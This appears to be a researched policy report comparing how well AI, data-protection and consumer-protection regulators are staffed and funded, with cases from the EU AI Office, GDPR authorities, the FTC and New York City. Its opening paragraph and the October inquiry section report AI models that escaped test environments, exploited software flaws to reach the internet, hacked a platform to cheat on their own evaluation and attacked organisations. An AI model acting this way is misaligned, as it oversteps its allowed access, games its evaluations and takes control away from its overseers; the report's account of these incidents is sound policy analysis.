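In July, shortly before the gap closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. According to Stan, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Nobody can say whether a working enforcer would have prevented either incident. Because the companies disclosed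 the incidents themselves, the AI Office did not have to discover them.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office assumed in these letters that developers had already drafted their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It asked developers of the riskiest models additional questions. Mätzler, whose law firm represents such developers, describes the office as very cooperative until then.

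The office didn't write to every developer. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A small team might reasonably concentrate on the firms it knows least about. Christoph notes that the Commission has also said firms that haven't signed the code of practice, of which Meta is the best known, can expect more requests and must give more detailed answers. This resembles Kleiman's strategy of telling people in advance whom the enforcer will look at first, and it gives developers a reason to sign at no cost to the office. The office may also be going easier on developers it is on good terms with.

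In October the inquiry into the two incidents became public. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing their replies.

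The greatest obstacle to these cases may be the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the rules don't reach them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission promised guidance on the exemption, but the example it gave was medical research. If the exemption covers escapes from a test environment, the Commission would lose however many officials it had.

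The AI Office's speed compares well with that of a larger team. The Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that the team responsible had more staff, with years of experience in competition cases. If proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open in December or January, the AI Office will have taken four or five months, though both companies had already admitted the basic facts, which made its task easier.

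### Forty officials and a few large firms

The AI Office's position is close to the left-hand column of the table in the second section, where eight staff could deter five developers. As an illustration, suppose that ten developers make models in the riskiest class, that half of the office's 40 or so safety staff work on cases, and that each case takes ten person-years, a little more than the California Department of Justice expected for illegal gambling. Those staff could then finish two cases a year, and each developer would face a one in five chance of a case each year.

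The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, so a 20% yearly chance of being fined gives an expected loss of up to €60 million a year. At the same 20% chance, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation gives an expected loss of $200,000. In this example, tying the fine to turnover raises the expected loss much more than extra staff could.

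If the unit had the 160 supervisors Pour Demain called for and the number of cases grew in proportion, the chance of a case would rise to four in five and the expected loss would quadruple. But if the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the expected loss would fall by 90%, more than cancelling the effect of the extra staff. The Commission's willingness to impose large fines on American companies may matter more than its headcount. None of its early proceedings under the Digital Services Act ended in a fine within the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings still changed how platforms behaved, but offers no measurements.

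The office has to understand the models as well as deter violations, and both are reasons for more staff. Its information requests take little effort to send, and a developer that ignores one risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on models. The developer does most of the work of answering, but someone then has to read the answer and judge whether the company's account of its own security is true. Two months after the October requests, the Commission hadn't finished doing this. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified. The new duties under the Omnibus will also take up the time of the same technical staff.

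It is too early to tell whether the Act has made developers safer. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents before anyone could compel them to, and several large developers signed the code of practice a year before the Commission could fine them. They might have done so because they expected enforcement, or because they were already doing most of what was requested. A change in how a developer tests or contains its models would be evidence that the Act constrains developers, but the inquiry hasn't yet led to one in public.

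The national authorities can't copy this approach. They will have to supervise thousands of employers, lenders and public bodies, few of which will report their own violations. An authority with 25 staff and 10,000 deployers to supervise would reach about one deployer in 800 each year if all its staff worked on cases that each took two person-years.

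## Data protection authorities: budgets, fines and compliance

The AI Act depends on each member state paying an authority to supervise thousands of ordinary organisations. Europe has already tried this arrangement with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with personal data. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, with a maximum fine of 4% of worldwide yearly turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

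When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, its best-known forecast was that firms would save about €2.3 billion a year by dealing with one set of rules instead of 27. National governments would pay for enforcement. Article 52 requires them to give their authorities the resources they need but sets no amount, so the law contains no estimate to compare budgets with.

The nearest substitutes are audits and requests from later years, some of which have been collected by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities meet. In 2021 auditors at Lithuania's justice ministry concluded that the country's data protection inspectorate needed 32 more posts, and the government added 14, according to the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022). Belgium's authority thought it needed 10 more people in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 25 in 2024.

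### Bigger budgets almost everywhere

Across the EU, data protection authorities' staff grew by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). Of the 28 national authorities whose budgets the EDPB (2023) could compare, 27 expected more money in 2024 than they had in 2020, and 12 expected an increase of over 50%. But EU prices rose by a little over a fifth in those years, so at least seven authorities lost buying power.

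Most authorities still say they have too little. Riehle's *GDPR in Practice* (2024) reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of their representatives, from all 27 member states, in 2022 and 2023. They described large numbers of complaints, a growing workload and a lack of money and staff. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* presents these as obstacles to their work. Most authorities had told FRA much the same in 2014, when they said they couldn't afford specialists or modern tools for analysing evidence. Officials have an obvious reason to say their office needs more money, so these answers are weaker evidence than the Lithuanian audit. But the workload did grow, and the GDPR formally gave the authorities far more to do than the older law had.

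The table compares resources with results in seven countries. The fines are from the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the other figures are from the two earlier EDPB documents.

| | Budget growth, 2020–24 | Staff, 2020 to 2024 | Average months to close a complaint | Fines in 2025 | Value of fines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 64% | 145 to 260 | 5.5 | 4 | €530.8 million |
| Luxembourg | 34% | Fewer than 100 | 9 | 7 | €0.2 million |
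| Germany (18 authorities) | No figure | 912 to 1,095 | No figure | 499 | €48.1 million |
| France | 39% | 225 to 298 | 6 | 84 | €486.9 million |
| Netherlands | 62% | 184 to 260 | No figure | 4 | €1.2 million |
| Estonia | 93% | 16 filled posts in 2022 | 3 | 5 | €3.1 million |
| Slovakia | 6% | Fewer than 100 | 9 | 542 | €0.5 million |

The authorities with the most money do not reliably impose the most fines. France and the Netherlands had similar staff numbers, but France imposed about 400 times as much in fines. Slovakia's authority called its staffing "very critical" in 2022 and got almost no extra money, yet in 2025 it issued more fines than any other country's authority, averaging about €865 each.

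Other measures of output are no easier to link to staff. In 2022 Estonia's authority made 332 decisions using its corrective powers, which include warnings, reprimands, orders and fines. That is about 20 for each filled post. Germany's authorities made 3,261, about three per person, and the Dutch authority made 17 with 174 staff. The authorities must be counting different things, perhaps routine orders in Estonia and only long formal cases in the Netherlands. Such a comparison therefore can't establish that money has no effect, but it does show that authorities with similar means choose very different work.

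In 2022, Germany's data protection authorities told the Board that they could do only basic processing of complaints and data breach reports, and that they needed more people to investigate on their own initiative. Reactive work comes first and uses up the budget, as fixed costs do in the formula C = F + N × s × c.

### How rarely a complaint ends in a fine

On average, 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*, which uses EDPB statistics. Noyb is an Austrian privacy group that files many of the complaints itself.

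The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, examined cross-border cases, which usually involve the largest companies, in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). It counted 159 enforcement measures by late 2022, 64% of them reprimands. It also found that 83% of cross-border complaints in Ireland ended in an amicable settlement, in which the company typically gives the complainant what they asked for and the authority closes the file.

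The 1.3% figure is weaker evidence of poor enforcement than it appears, because many cases don't involve a violation and a fine is often the wrong response to a small one. Someone who wants a company to delete an old account is better served by a settlement in five months than by a fine in five years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 11,734 cases in 2025 and imposed four fines, but those four made up nearly half the value of all GDPR fines in Europe.

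This defence of settlements is incomplete because a settlement fixes the problem for the person who complained, while the company may go on treating everyone else the same way. In terms of the deterrence condition, a firm that expects to settle faces a penalty of roughly zero, so it loses almost nothing by waiting for a complaint.

### Ireland: more money, larger fines, slow cases

Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises them for the whole EU. Its budget was about €1.7 million in 2013 and €11.7 million in 2018. In 2025 it was €29.12 million, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the staff had grown to 295.

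The DPC had imposed €785,000 in fines under the GDPR by the end of 2020, and it imposed more than €4 billion over the next five years. This increase fits the view that more funding leads to more enforcement, but big inquiries take years, so some large fines would probably have arrived around then on a smaller budget too.

The Data Protection Commission's inquiry numbers seem to be based on when each inquiry began, so they can be used to estimate how long inquiries take. The Commission lists five fines with consecutive inquiry numbers from July 2019. None of the five organisations was a very large technology company, and none of the cases appears to have needed other countries' agreement.

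| Organisation | Decision | Approximate length | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| University College Dublin | December 2020 | 1 year 5 months | €70,000 |
| Irish Credit Bureau | March 2021 | 1 year 8 months | €90,000 |
| Slane Credit Union | January 2022 | 2 years 6 months | €5,000 |
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board | June 2025 | 5 years 11 months | €125,000 |
| University of Limerick | December 2025 | 6 years 5 months | €98,000 |

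The DPC's staff roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, yet two ordinary domestic cases took about six years. The most likely explanation is that managers moved staff to inquiries into large companies and left small cases waiting. That choice is defensible, but it means the extra money paid for a different mix of cases and didn't speed up all of them.

Ordinary complaints take much less time, five and a half months on average, but the DPC began to fall behind on those as well. New cases rose 45% in 2025, to 16,160, while concluded cases rose 12% and funding rose less than 4%. New cases exceeded concluded cases by 581 in 2024 and by more than 4,400 in 2025. Many complainants had used AI to prepare their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. Agencies that enforce AI laws should expect the same, because AI has so far reduced the work of writing a long complaint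 much more than the work of resolving one.

The DPC asked for €39.8 million for 2026, an increase of more than a third, and got about €3 million extra. *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the DPC complained in its request of an "unfair" narrative that it was soft on big technology companies. It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, while the DPC had 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work.

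The DPC faced hiring constraints as well as financial ones. It had underspent its budget in earlier years, and in 2025 a government department told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. It had also reported difficulty competing with private employers for lawyers and technologists, according to Foxe's *Data Protection Commission asked for extra €4m in funding for new hires*. It had hoped to have 320 staff by the end of 2025. Italy had a similar gap in 2022, when 61 of the 200 posts provided for by law were empty. An appropriation limits what an agency can spend on staff, but the number it employs also depends on whether it can fill its posts.

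### Luxembourg's single large fine

Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, then the largest GDPR fine. The authority had fewer than 100 staff. In 2023, Luxembourg told the EDPB that five people worked on cross-border cooperation, while Ireland reported 200.

So an authority doesn't need hundreds of staff to impose a very large fine. Luxembourg's administrative court dismissed the company's appeal in March 2025, and the company was reportedly considering a further appeal, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026).

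But one large case doesn't show steady enforcement. That case accounts for nearly all of Luxembourg's GDPR fines, which the Commission's 2024 figures put at €746 million, according to PPC Land's *GDPR report*. In 2025 the authority issued seven fines totalling €216,061. This suggests that a small agency has the budget for one well-chosen case. A second company that broke the law in the same year might well have escaped punishment, although companies that don't know which of them the agency will pursue may still comply.

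### What slows a large case

Under the GDPR's lead-authority rule, often called the one-stop shop, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. A case goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to any national authority, or an authority opens a case itself.
2. The lead authority investigates and shares what it finds with the other authorities concerned.
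3. It sends them a draft decision.
4. If they object, it revises the draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB, which decides by vote.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision.

The rule spares companies from facing 27 regulators at once. It also means that one national regulator must supervise a global company on its own budget, while the others can do little except object. Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, calls Ireland the "go to" jurisdiction for non-enforcement, a remark noyb has published alongside its own statistics on delays.

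Disputes between authorities explain only a small part of the delay. A binding decision to settle one has taken three months on average and the work of 3.5 EDPB staff. The €530 million TikTok case took about three and a half years, and a pair of Meta cases that ended in December 2024 took about six years. Most of that time must have gone to investigating, drafting and hearing the company's side.

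France's fines help show the effect of the one-stop shop. Rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, come from a separate EU law that the one-stop shop doesn't cover. In September 2025 France's authority used them to fine Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, even though both companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The two fines account for nearly all of France's total for the year. The Dutch authority, with almost as many staff, could in principle have done the same, so the French result reflects the authority's choice to use its freedom to act as well as the freedom itself.

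#### Appeals

A company fined by Ireland's Data Protection Commission doesn't have to pay until a court confirms the fine. By April 2026 the commission had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion it had imposed, or about 0.5%. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Eleven fines on technology companies, together worth just over €4 billion, were still under appeal.

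Courts have barely reached the substance of some of these appeals. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2026 on whether the company could directly challenge the EDPB's part in that decision.

Delay and the risk of losing both weaken deterrence, and the deterrence condition from the second section can include them:

p × q × f ÷ (1 + i)^t > g

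Suppose a fine of €225 million has an 80% chance of surviving appeal, and the company would pay it after five years, earning 5% a year on the money in the meantime. The fine is then worth about €141 million on the day the authority imposes it, a loss of more than a third. If the courts add interest, the loss is smaller. A larger budget can help an authority hire better lawyers and raise the chance that the fine survives, but it can do little about the delay, which depends on the courts.

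#### Political will

The strongest evidence that the DPC was reluctant comes from other regulators. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU-level cases by majority vote, and had overruled only one other country's regulator this way, once. In the WhatsApp case, the DPC first proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The other authorities pushed it up to at least four and a half times that amount, although no authority's budget had changed.

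The DPC also challenged in court three 2022 decisions in which the EDPB told it to investigate Meta's services further. It argued that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025. A regulator can have principled reasons to resist such instructions, since the GDPR protects its independence, but the DPC still used legal resources to avoid opening investigations.

The disagreements have recently subsided. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it attributes to growing consensus among the authorities. The DPC's fines have stayed large since then, which suggests it has moved closer to its peers, although the other authorities may also have grown tired of objecting.

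Enforcement problems extend beyond Ireland. The Austrian authority's budget more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, yet decisions that the law requires within six months often take three years, even in simple cases about cookie banners, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*. The authority blames a sharp increase in complaints, while noyb thinks the authority is structurally unable to work efficiently, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

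### What 75,000 German firms changed

Fines and case counts measure what authorities do, not whether firms change their behaviour. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, measured one part of that behaviour directly, firms' privacy policies. The GDPR requires these policies to disclose certain facts, such as the legal basis for using the data, in clear and plain language. An official can check the disclosures against a list, but whether the language is plain is a matter of judgment, so violations of that requirement are harder to prove.

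#### The inspection model

The model has one firm and one regulator. A privacy policy is worth v to the firm if nobody challenges it. The firm has two duties, disclosure and readability, and each costs k to fulfil. If the regulator checks a duty that the firm has neglected, it detects the violation with probability π_d for disclosure and a lower probability, π_r, for readability. A firm that is caught gets nothing. A well-funded regulator can check both duties, but a poorly funded one has to choose which to check.

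Suppose the regulator can check both. A firm that fulfils both duties earns v − 2k. A firm that fulfils only disclosure earns (1 − π_r)(v − k), because it escapes with probability 1 − π_r. Fulfilling both pays better when

k < v × π_r ÷ (1 + π_r)

A poorly funded regulator has to keep the firm guessing. If it always checked disclosure, every firm would neglect readability, and it would want to switch. So in equilibrium it checks each duty some of the time, and the threshold for full compliance is lower. With invented values of v = 100, π_d = 0.9 and π_r = 0.6, the model gives these results:

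| Cost of each duty | Regulator can check one duty | Regulator can check both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 26.5 | Firm fulfils both | Firm fulfils both |
| 26.5 to 37.5 | Firm fulfils one: disclosure 60% of the time, readability 40% | Firm fulfils both |
| 37.5 to 50 | Firm fulfils one: disclosure 60% of the time, readability 40% | Firm fulfils disclosure only |

Ganglmair and colleagues predict from this that extra money will improve readability more than disclosure. This holds in the middle row, where disclosure rises from 60% to 100% and readability from 40% to 100%. In the bottom row, extra money makes readability worse, because the firm knows that the regulator will check disclosure and puts its effort there. So whether the prediction holds depends on how many firms have middling costs, which nobody has measured.

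#### Measuring a privacy policy

The study collected 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021, mostly from the Internet Archive's old copies of websites. To measure disclosure, it assigned each paragraph one of 50 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It counted the topics in each policy, and also its words, giving more weight to paragraphs on topics the GDPR requires.

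The study measured readability in two ways. The German Flesch score is 180 minus the average sentence length in words, minus 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word, so a higher score means easier text. The LIW is the average sentence length plus the percentage of words with seven or more syllables, so a higher score means harder text. The study included the LIW because, of the many indices available, it best matched about 4,000 human judgments of which of two passages was easier.

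#### The result

The average number of topics in firms' privacy policies jumped in the quarter when the GDPR began to apply, before any authority could have finished a case under the new law. Comparing the same firms before and after, Ganglmair and colleagues report about 50% more topics and 80% more relevant words. These percentages are approximations based on logarithms, and an exact conversion gives larger increases of about 63% and 118%. There was no such jump in 2016, when the EU passed the law. So a duty that is easy to check changed the behaviour of tens of thousands of firms that no authority had inspected.

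Readability hardly moved. The Flesch score got about 4% worse, and the LIW improved by 0.4%.

They then compared firms in different German states, which all enforce the same law through their own authorities. In 2018 these authorities' budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 for each firm in the state. A bigger budget made no significant difference to how much firms disclosed. Readability worsened less in states with bigger budgets when measured by the Flesch score, but the LIW showed no effect.

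The Flesch result is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. The effect is also small. Each extra euro per firm offset about 0.02 percentage points of the 4% decline, so cancelling the decline would take around €200 per firm, several times what the best-funded state spent. In the same regression, readability tended to fall as a state's budget grew, though less steeply after 2018. Saying that better-funded states have more readable policies would therefore overstate the finding.

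Readability was more clearly linked to how much scrutiny firms expected. In industries where Britain's data protection regulator had been most active before 2018, the Flesch score fell by 3.2%, compared with 4.5% in industries it had left alone. But the score fell most in industries with a medium level of activity. States and industries also differ in ways other than enforcement. In Germany, for example, budgets per firm were much higher in the city-states of Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg and in the north-east than elsewhere. The study therefore can't prove that enforcement caused the differences in readability.

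### AI duties that an inspector can't check at a glance

Some duties in AI laws resemble the disclosure duties in the study. Anyone can see whether a large developer has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, or whether an employer in Colorado tells applicants that it uses an automated tool. If firms treat these duties as German firms treated their disclosure duties, most will comply quickly even if the agency is small, and a bigger budget will add little.

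Other duties are as hard to check as the readability of a privacy policy, or harder. A privacy policy is public, but an official needs information from inside the company to find out whether a developer followed its framework, or whether the person who reviewed a rejected application really thought about it. The budget matters more for these duties, and an agency with money only to write rules, like Colorado's, may get firms to produce the paperwork and little else.

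Ganglmair and colleagues assume that a check of either duty detects a violation more than half the time, which seems optimistic for AI. If π_r is 0.2 instead of 0.6, a firm facing a regulator that checks everything fulfils the hard duty only when it costs less than 16.7, down from 37.5. Spending on more checks wouldn't help, because the regulator in this example already checks every firm. It would need people who are better at finding violations. Data protection authorities were short of such people in 2020, when only six of them had more than ten specialist technical investigators and seven states had one or two, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*.

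Hamburg's data protection authority has already enforced a duty much like one in Colorado's SB 26-189. A finance company used an algorithm to reject credit card applications from people with good credit ratings, and didn't properly explain the rejections when the applicants asked why. The authority fined it €492,000 in 2025. The applicants knew the company had rejected them and that its answer was inadequate, so they could report the violation themselves. If the company had given them a plausible but false explanation, somebody would have had to test the algorithm to discover that it was false.

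## Consumer protection agencies and New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Hamburg's authority could fine the finance company without an AI law because data protection law already covered the company's conduct. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is consumer protection law. The FTC and state attorneys general have brought AI cases under it, and legislators have assigned the same offices to enforce several of the new AI laws.

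### Fewer staff than in 1979, and more than 80 laws

The FTC employed 1,746 full-time equivalent staff in 1979, 894 in 1989 and 1,292 in 2024, according to its own table. Its budget grew from $65 million in 1979 to $425.7 million in 2024, an increase of about half after inflation. The agency therefore spends about twice as much per employee, in real terms, as it did in 1979. Part of the money goes to outside help, and the agency's latest budget request includes about $78 million for advisory services.

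The American economy more than tripled in size over the same period, and Congress kept adding laws for the FTC to enforce. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress in April 2026, counts more than 80 laws. They include acts on telemarketing, children's online privacy, intimate deepfakes and fraud in opioid treatment.

About half of the staff work on consumer protection and the rest on competition. The consumer protection divisions for privacy, finance, marketing, advertising and enforcement have 348 posts in total. In the 2025 budget year the agency filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and issued nine of its own, or about one new case for every seven posts. Seven person-years is probably a high estimate for a single case, because the same staff also litigate older cases and write rules. It is within the range of 4.5 to 9 person-years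 that California's Department of Justice expected for an illegal gambling case.

In the same year the public sent the FTC more than 9.2 million reports about fraud, identity theft and unwanted calls. The agency uses them as leads and can't pursue most of them. A single settlement with Amazon over Prime subscriptions accounted for $2.5 billion of the roughly $2.8 billion that companies had to pay in penalties and refunds. Amazon also accounted for a similar share of Luxembourg's data protection fines.

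Congress cut the FTC's budget by about 10% for 2026, to $383.6 million. The agency had requested a cut of about that size, proposing a budget $42 million smaller, with 32 fewer posts in consumer protection, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff*. Funding therefore did not fall short of the agency's official request, but a federal agency's request has to fit the president's budget and may not reflect what its managers think they need.

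A year later the FTC wanted its budget returned to $426.7 million. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency faced expensive lawsuits and needed to hire lawyers and economists. A former FTC staff member writes in Populist Solutions' *Fund the FTC* that the cut has hurt the agency's capacity, but gives no figures. The same post reports that a House subcommittee chose to keep the budget at $384 million.

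#### Absorbing the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Even the larger request includes no new money for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its $1.01 million increase over the 2025 level consists of $700,000 for a pay rise and $310,000 for a personnel computer system, and the number of consumer protection staff stays at 583. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee a month before enforcement began, describes building a website for complaints about platforms and looking for staff with the right skills. The FTC has not requested money to cover the Congressional Budget Office's $4 million estimate, so it will have to pay the cost from the budget for its other work.

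Congress has sometimes gone further and formally abandoned a duty it had assigned. A 1991 banking law gave the FTC several responsibilities that it lacked the resources and expertise to carry out. Since 1992 Congress has forbidden the agency to spend money on some or all of them, and the 2027 request would keep part of the ban. Texas included a milder version of this arrangement in HB 149 from the start.

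### Eleven AI cases

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. They relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) quotes Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, as saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The first five rows of the table are the cases listed in Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024).

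| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Claims about an "AI lawyer" | $193,000 and limits on such claims |
| Ascend Ecom | Promises of income from AI-run online shops | Ban on selling business opportunities; $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Similar promises | Same ban; owner hands over assets for refunds |
| FBA Machine | Similar promises | Same ban; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
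| Rytr | A writing tool that could produce fake reviews | Ban on review-writing services, which the FTC later set aside |
| IntelliVision | Claims that its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | Ban on unsupported claims |
| Evolv | Claims about AI security scanners | Limits on claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| accessiBe | Claims about an AI tool for making websites accessible | $1 million |
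| Workado | Claims that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | No payment; must have evidence for its claims |
| Air AI | Promises about earnings and refunds | Ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two others | Claims to target adverts using overheard conversations | $930,000 in total |

The Workado case shows what trained staff can do under an old law. Independent testing put the accuracy of Workado's AI-text detector at 53%, little better than a coin toss if half of the texts are AI-written. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that Workado had trained the model mainly on academic writing but advertised it for general use. The FTC only had to compare the advertisement with the evidence, without showing that the detector was unsafe or defining an acceptable error rate.

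The company must now keep proof of any claim, tell its customers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report every year for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. In 2025 the FTC reviewed more than 360 matters, involving about 1,700 defendants, to see whether the defendants were obeying such orders.

Workado paid nothing, though, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. For forty years the agency got money back for consumers through another part of the FTC Act, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this part didn't allow it. The FTC has asked Congress to change the law. It can still win money when a company also breaks one of its specific rules, such as the rule on selling business opportunities, which helps explain why the biggest judgments in the table are against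 schemes that promised an income. An ordinary company therefore risks almost no penalty for its first exaggerated claim, and hiring more investigators would do little to deter such claims.

The FTC's cases still bring the companies legal fees and bad publicity, and the agency can monitor them for years. But nobody has measured whether the cases led other AI companies to change their advertising. Most of the targets were small, and none is a leading model developer.

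#### The order that the FTC withdrew

The FTC reversed one of the eleven cases, its 2024 action against Rytr, which sold a service that wrote many kinds of text, including product reviews. The complaint alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people and that the service itself was unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering anything that generated reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented.

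In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission set aside the Rytr order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons for the decision. Companies can be liable for supplying the means of deception if they write the deceptive material themselves, sell something inherently deceptive, or know or should know that a customer will use their product to break the law. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anybody had published a false one. Ferguson thought the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and word processors.

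That is a serious legal argument, and the original case may have been weak. But the FTC's budget was $425.7 million in both 2024 and 2025, so money had nothing to do with the reversal. Rytr is also the only case in the table in which the FTC objected to what an AI tool could do rather than what its seller said about it. DiResta describes a "dual approach" since the change of administration, in which the agency still pursues false claims about AI but has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do.

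The FTC's priorities may even work against state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving its users if it steers a system's answers towards undisclosed goals. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that developers could face legal risk if they alter their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly saying so. A developer could avoid the problem by telling users, though the FTC warns that a line buried in the terms of service is not enough.

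### What attorneys general can do without an AI law

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024, more than a year before HB 149 took effect, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's investigators concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about the limits of its products.

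In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over allegations that the company's AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Massachusetts had no law on AI in lending, and the attorney general relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws to police the kind of harm that Colorado wrote SB 24-205 to prevent.

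The old laws have produced settlements, payments and bans, while nobody ever enforced SB 24-205. For false advertising, an old law with trained staff probably constrains companies more than a new law without them. An FTC lawyer who has spent years on fake business opportunities can recognise one that mentions AI, and the courts already know the legal tests.

But the two kinds of law don't cover the same conduct. IntelliVision got into trouble because it claimed its software was free of bias. A company that sells equally biased software without making claims about it is much harder to accuse of deception. Fair lending and employment laws do cover biased decisions, but someone has to discover the bias first. Laws that require companies to publish audits, notices or safety frameworks are meant to help with that, and they could also make the old laws more useful. If a large developer publishes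 the safety framework that SB 53 requires and then ignores it, a lawyer could try to treat the framework as a false statement to customers.

Those benefits depend on companies publishing what the new laws require. New York City has had longer to test whether companies comply than any other place in the United States.

### Who decides whether Local Law 144 applies

New York City assigned Local Law 144, its law on hiring algorithms, to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has many other jobs. In August 2022 the DCWP adopted the law's penalties in *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), a set of rules that also covered foie gras and cinema captions. An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one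 every day for a year could therefore owe about $546,500. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), skipping it would save money on average only if the yearly chance of that maximum penalty were below about 3.7%.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The DCWP's final rules, published in April 2023, interpret "substantially assist" narrowly. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool meets the test if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test, so a firm whose recruiters glance at a score before reading an application can conclude that the law doesn't require it to publish an audit or give notice.

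Employers used this freedom straight away. One lawyer quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* said that several clients put their audits aside once the final rules changed the definition. Another lawyer had heard from organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative". Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said that employers could "sort of unilaterally opt out" of the law.

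### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (3.3%). Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that an outsider can't tell whether one with no audit is breaking the law, has decided that its tool falls outside it, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

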